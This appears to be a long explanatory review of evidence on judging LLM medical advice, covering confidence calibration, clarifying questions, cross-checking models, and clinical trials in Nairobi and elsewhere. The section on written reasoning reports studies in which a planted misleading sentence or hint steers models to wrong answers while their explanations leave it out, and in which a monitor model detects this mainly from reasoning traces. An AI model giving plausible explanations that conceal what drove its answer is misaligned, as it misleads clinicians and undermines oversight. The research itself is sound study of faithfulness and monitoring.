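If an LLM tells a patient to stop taking warfarin, and the patient stopped two years ago, a clinician who compares the advice with the chart will notice. Many errors are harder to see, and the clinician then has little evidence besides the answer itself. The answer may include a confidence level, reasons, citations or a request for missing information. The clinician can also repeat the question, or put it to another model, and compare the answers. These signals help only if they differ between right and wrong answers.

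### What "80% confident" means

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × | accuracy in group − confidence in group |

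Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 35 are right. It is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. Comparing only its average confidence with its overall accuracy would miss both errors, because both figures are 75%.

Even a model with an ECE of zero can give a misleading confidence score for an individual patient. Suppose a model answers a question about each of 100 patients with 80% confidence, and 80 answers are right. It is right about 76 of the 80 patients with healthy kidneys, but only 4 of the 20 with kidney failure. An answer about a patient with kidney failure therefore has only a 20% chance of being right. A tester could check kidney patients separately, but every patient belongs to many groups at once, and no test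 includes enough people with each combination of conditions. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange described a similar pattern in which models gave unfamiliar patients the same confidence scores as textbook cases.

Calibrated confidence can also be useless for identifying wrong answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), two open models were strongly overconfident, and adjusting a single number that softens all of a model's probabilities removed most of the calibration error. This kind of adjustment corrects confidence on average but doesn't show which answers are wrong. The paper therefore recommends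 also reporting discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence scores on medical tasks

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 examination questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100.

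| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Within these averages, the expected calibration error (ECE) varied threefold by specialty, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of this error is noise. With only 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would still show an ECE of roughly 0.02 to 0.05. The skin disease result is therefore close to the best possible on this test, but the result for social and preventive medicine is too large to dismiss as noise.

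Good calibration on one task doesn't carry over reliably to another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models on oral blistering diseases and found an expected calibration error (lower is better) of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3. Boie and colleagues had ranked the two companies' earlier models in the opposite order. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found that GPT-5's confidence rose with its accuracy on hip impingement, but *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relationship between GPT-5's confidence and accuracy.

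The least useful confidence scores come from *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attack diagnosis from electrocardiograms. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. These differences are too small to help a clinician decide which tracings to read again.

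Confidence should also fall when important information is missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this with 500 examination questions. They first added warnings that details might be missing, without removing any. The models' confidence barely changed, and they were about as accurate as before. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, stayed between 82% and 84%, so a large drop in confidence would have made its calibration worse, although the researchers count the steady confidence as a failure.

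The second test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. However, GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, so it responded to the change to some extent. The test is a little unfair because the question still contained all the facts about the patient, so the right answer was strictly "none of these", which the models could not choose. A fairer test would delete a fact that the diagnosis depends on, such as how quickly a headache began.

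### An LLM and two specialists predict a complication

If the woman with the sudden headache had a bleed around the brain, parts of her brain could lose their blood supply between about the third and fourteenth day, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists predicted it. The study used the records of 216 patients at one Turkish hospital, of whom 60 developed the complication, 141 did not and 15 remained unclear. The model and the specialists saw the same data, first from day 1, then from days 1 and 3, and finally from days 1, 3 and 5.

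| | GPT-5.5 | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, day 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| AUC, days 1 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AUC, days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| "Low risk" for patients who developed the complication, all three stages | 12 of 180 (7%) | 25 of 180 (14%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |

The model was about as good as the specialists at telling apart the patients who would and wouldn't develop the complication (discrimination). Ay and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a shortfall of up to 0.10 as "non-inferior", which is generous when the scores are only 0.2 to 0.25 above guessing. The model met this standard at every stage, but it had given exact percentages while the specialists chose among four ranges. When the researchers sorted its percentages into the same ranges, it no longer met the standard on day 1. A simple score for brain swelling on the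 admission scan reached 0.72, and the model was not significantly better.

The model gave much less false reassurance than the specialists (last row of the table) because it called fewer patients "low risk" overall, whether or not they developed the complication. It did so in 21.8% of its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists. Among patients who never developed the complication, it gave this reassurance 30.5% of the time, compared with about 53%. An assessor who never said "low risk" would give no false reassurance, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that the model is safer.

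An odds ratio can separate how well someone tells patients apart from where they set the threshold. It compares the odds of a "low risk" label in patients who stayed well with the odds in patients who didn't. The ratio is about 6 for the model and roughly 7 and 4.5 for the specialists, so the model's label was about as informative as theirs. The specialists could have matched the model's rate of false reassurance by setting a stricter standard for "low risk", but this would have meant more monitoring and more scans. That may be worthwhile for a dangerous and treatable complication, but the hospital should choose the threshold deliberately.

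The model's predictions didn't improve much as data accumulated. Some of the later data came from patients who already had the complication, which made the complication easier to "predict". Among the 185 patients who had no sign of it by day 5, the model's AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 at the three stages. The study excluded 13 patients who had died or been declared brain-dead before day 5, so it provides little evidence about the most severe cases.

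The model estimated each patient's risk of the complication and gave a confidence in that estimate. The risks were fairly well calibrated, though slightly too high once the day-5 data were added. The confidence was nearly useless for telling which predictions a doctor could trust and which needed another look, because it averaged about 74% for correct predictions and 73% for incorrect ones. Ay and colleagues stress that about a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong. That error rate alone is not a fault, because predictions made with 75% confidence should be wrong a quarter of the time.

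### Why written reasoning can leave out the real cause

An LLM's written reasons can omit something that influenced its answer. Each word of the answer depends on everything in the context window, so a remark in the patient's notes can push the answer towards a diagnosis without being mentioned in the reasons. Written reasons still seem more informative than a number, because a doctor can disagree with them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation is hard to spot because it can still make medical sense.

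In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave invented evidence for a wrong option or asserted that the option was correct. For 1,153 of these questions, they also checked whether the model's reply mentioned the sentence.

| | Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Reply didn't mention the evidence | Reply didn't mention the assertion |
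|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often, and their replies mentioned it less. It moved GPT-5.4 by 71 points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a mistaken diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note until it looks established.

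The two open models mentioned the misleading sentence in their traces (the steps a reasoning model writes before it replies) in 81% to 98% of cases. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their strongest models, so a clinician using those models sees only the reply.

A misleading sentence can bias a reasoning trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the DeepSeek model and cut them off at various points. They attached each fragment to the same question without the misleading sentence and let the model finish. About the first third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not when the sentence had presented invented evidence, compared with nearly three-quarters when it had been a bare assertion. The reasoning itself was biased, but to a reader it would look like an ordinary argument for the wrong diagnosis.

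The researchers then had a smaller LLM look for misled answers, with a false alarm rate of 5% on clean ones. It caught 78% of the misled answers when it read the best traces, but at most 32% when it read only replies. Those figures probably overstate its performance, since its instructions drew on the same data. If 20 of every 1,000 answers were misled, a monitor reading replies would catch about 6 of them and raise 49 false alarms.

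*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. When a hint named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. Failing to mention the hint is more worrying than following it, because a hint this blunt is partly an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions.

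Another of their experiments is weaker evidence than it appears. They had each model quote the findings behind its answer, then deleted those findings from the question one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the stated reasons often weren't the real ones. But medical cases contain much redundant information, so a good doctor's diagnosis would usually survive the loss of one finding too. Overall, the deletions made all three models slightly less accurate. They report that deletions helped more than they harmed, but this compares the rate of helpful changes among the 8 to 14 questions each model had got wrong with the rate of harmful changes among the many it had got right.

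*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty. The study edited clinical details in questions for 14 mostly small models. In one example, it changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", and a Llama model still wrote about the acute form. In 72.9% of such edits, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. However, two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually right. Corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is better evidence that the answer often didn't depend on that reasoning, at least for these models on examination questions.

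### Are explanations a "false hope"?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations can't show whether an individual decision is right. They were writing about earlier systems, whose explanations typically highlighted the features or parts of an image that had most influenced a prediction. Afolabi and colleagues note that such methods don't reveal what the model has learned to associate with those features. If a heat map highlights the lower left lung, the doctor sees pneumonia there and assumes that the model detected it too, although the model may have responded to a drainage tube. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended validating the system thoroughly instead of relying on such explanations.

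An LLM can state why the lung matters, but this may not solve the problem, because the evidence on misleading sentences suggests that doctors may read too much into the stated reason too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) rejects written reasoning as an explanation on the same general grounds.

Readable models can prevent harm, as when researchers spotted the misleading asthma rule learned from the pneumonia data. This is a strong reason to inspect a system before anyone uses it, but such inspection is little help to a doctor judging one answer about one patient. The asthma rule was also part of the model, whereas an LLM generates a new explanation each time.

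Linzmayer and Elhadad note that researchers also disagree about what the tests show when a model's explanation leaves out a cue, and that some think the reasoning can still be faithful. If a colleague suggests a blood clot and a doctor then finds good evidence for one, the doctor's note can leave out the colleague and still give the real grounds for the diagnosis. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, but it is less reassuring when the suggestion was wrong and the model found grounds for it anyway.

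Explanations can also be useful without being faithful. A reviewer can check the claim that a patient's kidneys are healthy against the laboratory results, however the model arrived at its answer. The same is true of a cited source, which the reviewer can open. A real citation may still be to a trial that excluded patients like this one, and neither check reveals a fact that the answer left out. (Probes on a model's activations sometimes detect hazards that its answer misses, but clinicians don't see those.)

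### Asking for what is missing

In the sudden headache example, the model would have done better to ask how quickly the pain began. Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, describe a framework called BODHI that encourages such questions. BODHI has the model break down what is uncertain about the case, then applies rules about how firmly the model may answer. They tested it on 200 difficult health conversations, running each five times.

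| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an appropriate clarifying question, before | 7.8% | 0% |
| Replies with an appropriate clarifying question, with BODHI | 97.3% | 73.5% |
| Gain in overall quality of the replies | 16.6 points | 2.2 points |

The models could evidently ask good questions but didn't by default. However, when GPT-4o mini went from never asking to asking in three-quarters of its replies, the replies improved only slightly. Both models are also small and old. According to OpenAI, the full-sized GPT-4o scored 0% on this set of conversations, while GPT-5 with reasoning scored 46.2%, so newer models may have less to gain.

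A model's questions are a useful warning to a reviewer only if the model asks more often when something important is missing. A model that asks in 97% of its replies gives almost no warning. The questions could still improve care if someone answers them and the model changes its advice correctly. Lange, who worked on BODHI, told Managed Healthcare Executive that BODHI has so far been tested only on written cases.

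### Asking again, or asking another model

Repeating a question exposes random errors but not consistent ones. If a model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on every run, the majority of three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if it is always wrong about the same 10% of patients, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the three answers agree. ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient was a consistent error.

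Many of GPT-5.5's errors about delayed cerebral ischaemia seem to have been consistent from run to run. Ay and colleagues ran 20 patients' cases through the model three times, and its risk estimates differed by only 3.9 points on average. A model with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 makes many mistakes, and asking it again would mostly have produced the same ones. Disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is right.

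A second model is more useful for catching errors if it makes different ones, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that on the hardest questions, all the models that erred gave the same wrong answer. For example, when asked for the smallest human chromosome, they chose 22, as the numbering suggests, but the smallest is 21. This finding rests on only five questions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, six models all missed the same 16 questions from Chinese medical examinations, but their wrong answers differed on 13 of them. Comparing the answers would have revealed a problem on those 13 questions but not on the other 3.

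*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports that models' errors diverge, but its own statistics partly contradict this. On 233 questions, GPT-5.1 made 5 errors, Claude Opus 4.5 made 8 and Gemini Pro 3 made 9. The reported significance tests imply that Claude and Gemini each missed four of the five questions that GPT-5.1 missed. If the models erred independently, errors this rare would almost never overlap that much. Comparing GPT-5.1's answers with a second model's would have exposed few of its mistakes, unless the second model chose a different wrong option.

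Models become even less independent when they read the same material. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* gave 34 models identical evidence reports. The models agreed with one another more, but according to the study, this does not imply that they were more often right. If a chart contains a wrong diagnosis, two models that read it can both repeat the error. Lange worries that by using AI to check AI, the field ends up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching ...".

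Physicians' errors seem to overlap less with those of LLMs. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared the possible diagnoses that physicians and LLMs listed for written cases. When a model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. But the physicians made their diagnoses without seeing the model's fluent wrong answer.

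## Do clinicians decide better with a model, and do they catch its errors?

Physicians and LLMs often miss different diagnoses, so a physician who can consult a model might do better than either would alone. That depends on what the physician does when the two disagree. A high score for the model alone therefore doesn't guarantee a high score for the pair, and researchers need to test the physician alone, the model alone, and the physician with the model.

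In this made-up example, a doctor and a model diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right about 68 patients, only the doctor is right about 6, only the model is right about 22, and both are wrong about 4. Alone, the doctor gets 74 right and the model gets 90. How many they get right together depends on the 28 patients that only one of them diagnoses correctly.

| What the doctor does about those 28 patients (illustrative) | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
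|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 74 |
| Accepts the model's answer half the time, at random | 82 |
| Always accepts the model's answer | 90 |
| Always recognises which answer is right | 96 |

Even a doctor who rejected all six of the model's mistakes would have to accept at least 17 of its 22 corrections to do better than the model alone.

### Small gains on written cases

In a randomised trial in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use an LLM as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. Reviewers scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval [CI] −4 to 8). The LLM alone scored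 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% CI 2 to 30).

The physicians therefore gained little from a tool that outperformed them. The result for the LLM alone came from an exploratory analysis, and its interval is very wide. The trial is also three years old, and models have improved a lot since.

Later trials point to a small benefit. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies of 498 physicians and measured the benefit with Hedges' g, which puts different scoring systems on one scale:

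g ≈ (average score with the LLM − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

An earlier version of the meta-analysis found a standardized difference (g) of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29) between physicians with and without an LLM. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports that an updated version, which pools 42 studies and covers research up to June 2026, estimates it at 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). A difference of that size would put the average physician with an LLM ahead of about 59% of physicians without one. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it is a gain of about 4 points.

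The update made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it. The benefit varied widely between specialties and models, so the average may not apply to a particular hospital. Most of the studies were preprints or simulations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot*, a simulation study from 2026, notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases and structured tasks rather than live consultations.

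### Certified software that saved time

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, diagnostic software that has had European certification since March 2025. *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the trial's registration from Philipps University Marburg, describes the software as an LLM that looks up documents before it answers. The researchers recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and gave them three published cases of rheumatic disease. Each physician made a diagnosis unaided, then revised it with either Prof. Valmed or ordinary resources. The control group could use anything except LLMs, according to the trial listing on Syfrah.

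| | Prof. Valmed | Ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first choice, before using any help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct first choice, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three, afterwards | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The before-and-after figures come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), and the others from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Prof. Valmed helped the physicians, but no more than ordinary resources did. The difference in top-three accuracy could be due to chance. The time saving is clear and would be valuable in a busy clinic if accuracy really is the same.

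Prof. Valmed alone scored 33.3% for its first choice and 47.6% for its top three, nearly the same as the physicians who used it. Similar averages would be expected if the physicians had simply adopted its answers, but they don't prove it. The researchers also reported signs of substantial over-reliance. The test used only three cases, all rare diseases, so the percentages could be very different on another set.

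The physicians were overconfident before they used Prof. Valmed, and more so afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so the gap grew from 17 percentage points to 24. The control group was overconfident too, which suggests that looking things up raises confidence faster than accuracy even without an LLM.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest studies of LLM advice in real care come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice that the officer may open, and red if it finds a serious concern. The officer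 has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but still makes every decision.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one such visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

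*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given about half of the officers in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, checked the notes of 5,666 visits for errors. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions the researchers reported for the main study period.

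| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are substantial improvements, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. Some of these may be matters of opinion, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

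A more serious problem is that the panel judged the notes rather than the care itself. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 for those without it. If two officers ask the same questions but only one writes down all the answers, that officer will seem to have taken a better history. This may help explain why history-taking improved most, but it explains the drop in wrong prescriptions less convincingly.

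After the first month, Penda also coached the officers who had AI Consult, showed them how they ranked against their colleagues and publicly recognised those who used it well. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance (−3.0% to 11.1%). The later improvement is therefore the combined effect of the software, some early technical fixes and the coaching. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

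### Did the patients do better?

Error rates in notes are process measures, which describe what clinicians did or recorded. They matter because better care should lead to better outcomes, but the link can be weak. For example, many patients recover from a minor infection even if they get the wrong drug.

When Penda called patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients responded. Patients' later behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs, possibly because some were satisfied with getting the medicine they wanted.

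A later trial made patient outcomes its main test (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool judged each possible failure.

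Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw and adjusted comparisons probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on the statistical model.

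NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This could mislead readers, because there were slightly more failures with AI Consult, and only the adjusted odds were lower. The researchers put the plausible effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and a benefit that large now looks unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

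The trial's process measures were mixed too. In a review of 2,000 visits, the physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI Consult more highly (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific actions:

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision about antibiotics for patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
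| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |
| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test for it | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) |

AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the care, or improved care in ways that these measures missed. The antibiotic comparison is also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the tool's favour, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents, although the researchers added this analysis after the trial.

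### When patients supply the facts

Patients who consult an LLM directly have to choose which facts to report and interpret the reply without a clinician's training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. Some used an LLM, and others used whatever they normally would.

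Ranji writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the LLM gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but its accuracy "dropped dramatically" when the participants supplied the information. Some participants left out important details or misinterpreted the first reply. The LLM sometimes focused on a single term or gave inconsistent answers to similar descriptions. A score for the model alone is therefore a poor estimate of how well it will help a patient. However, the participants were acting out scenarios, and someone who is really ill may know more about the symptoms and try harder to describe them.

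A system that leads the interview could avoid some of these omissions. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) asks the patient questions and keeps a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried it with 100 real patients in Boston who had urgent primary care appointments. The patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their appointments, and their clinicians received the transcript and a summary.

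AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. Evaluators who didn't know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

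The clinicians had AMIE's possible diagnoses before they saw the patient, so the study doesn't compare a clinician alone with a model alone. AMIE's diagnoses may also have influenced what the clinicians wrote in the chart, and therefore the final diagnosis that the researchers used to score AMIE. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

A physician watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study also left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, where a mistake might do the most harm.

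### Doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested whether doctors notice bad advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

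| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37 points in the cases with errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

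The researchers conclude that the errors caused automation bias, but the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't establish how much of the drop that bias explains. A physician given flawed advice loses the help of good advice and may also be misled. If a physician would solve 70% of cases unaided, 90% with good advice and 55% with bad advice, the trial would record a drop of 35 points, of which only 15 would be harm from the bad advice.

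The error rate was also artificial. A doctor who notices that half of the recommendations are wrong may start to distrust the rest, whereas a doctor who has seen hundreds of good ones may stop checking. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own errors.

A study of mammograms suggests that even specialists follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The experiment simulated an imaging AI, not an LLM, and the comparison again lacks a score for the same mammograms without any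 suggestion.

### A traffic light for the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make physicians more careful with LLM advice. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged across three LLMs from different families.

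The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers call the cues a behavioural nudge, a prompt that changes what people pay attention to. But the traffic light also gave physicians new information by showing whether three other models rated the advice as accurate. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from closer attention and how much from this second opinion.

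The second opinion probably works better on planted errors than on natural ones. Researchers plant an error by changing a recommendation, and other models are not especially likely to make the same mistake. But models sometimes make the same natural errors, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

### Harmful advice and ignored advice in practice

Errors in real consultations are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they are. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda's officers used an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when they clicked a button.

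The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Officers fully adopted this advice in 25 of these visits, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48 (42%). The researchers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

The 42% may understate how carefully the officers read the advice. In 37 responses, one problem was that the model had left out a critical possible diagnosis. If the officer's final notes also left it out, they would match the harmful response even if the officer had ignored the model's advice. The patient would be no better off, since nobody would have considered the diagnosis.

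Officers also ignored good advice. In the later *Nature Medicine* trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They rated 918 as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed only 195, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this uneven use may have weakened any effect on patients.

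Missing or ignoring an alert can be as dangerous as following bad advice. During the first month of the earlier Penda study, an infant with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The officer may never have seen them, because the software was not yet displaying red alerts reliably.

A randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist showed less sign of over-reliance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's content. But the notes could also be similar because the doctors made little use of the chatbot, in which case the trial provides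 little evidence about whether they would have caught its mistakes.

### Does regular use erode skill?

Clinicians need their own skills to catch a model's errors, and Agweyu and colleagues warn in their *Nature Medicine* paper that long-term reliance on automated reasoning could erode those skills. They cite, among other work, an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which reported a risk of skill loss among doctors after exposure to AI. The study is only indirect evidence about LLMs, because its AI system analysed images, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out why a patient is breathless. The study was also observational, so other changes over the same period could have affected the result.

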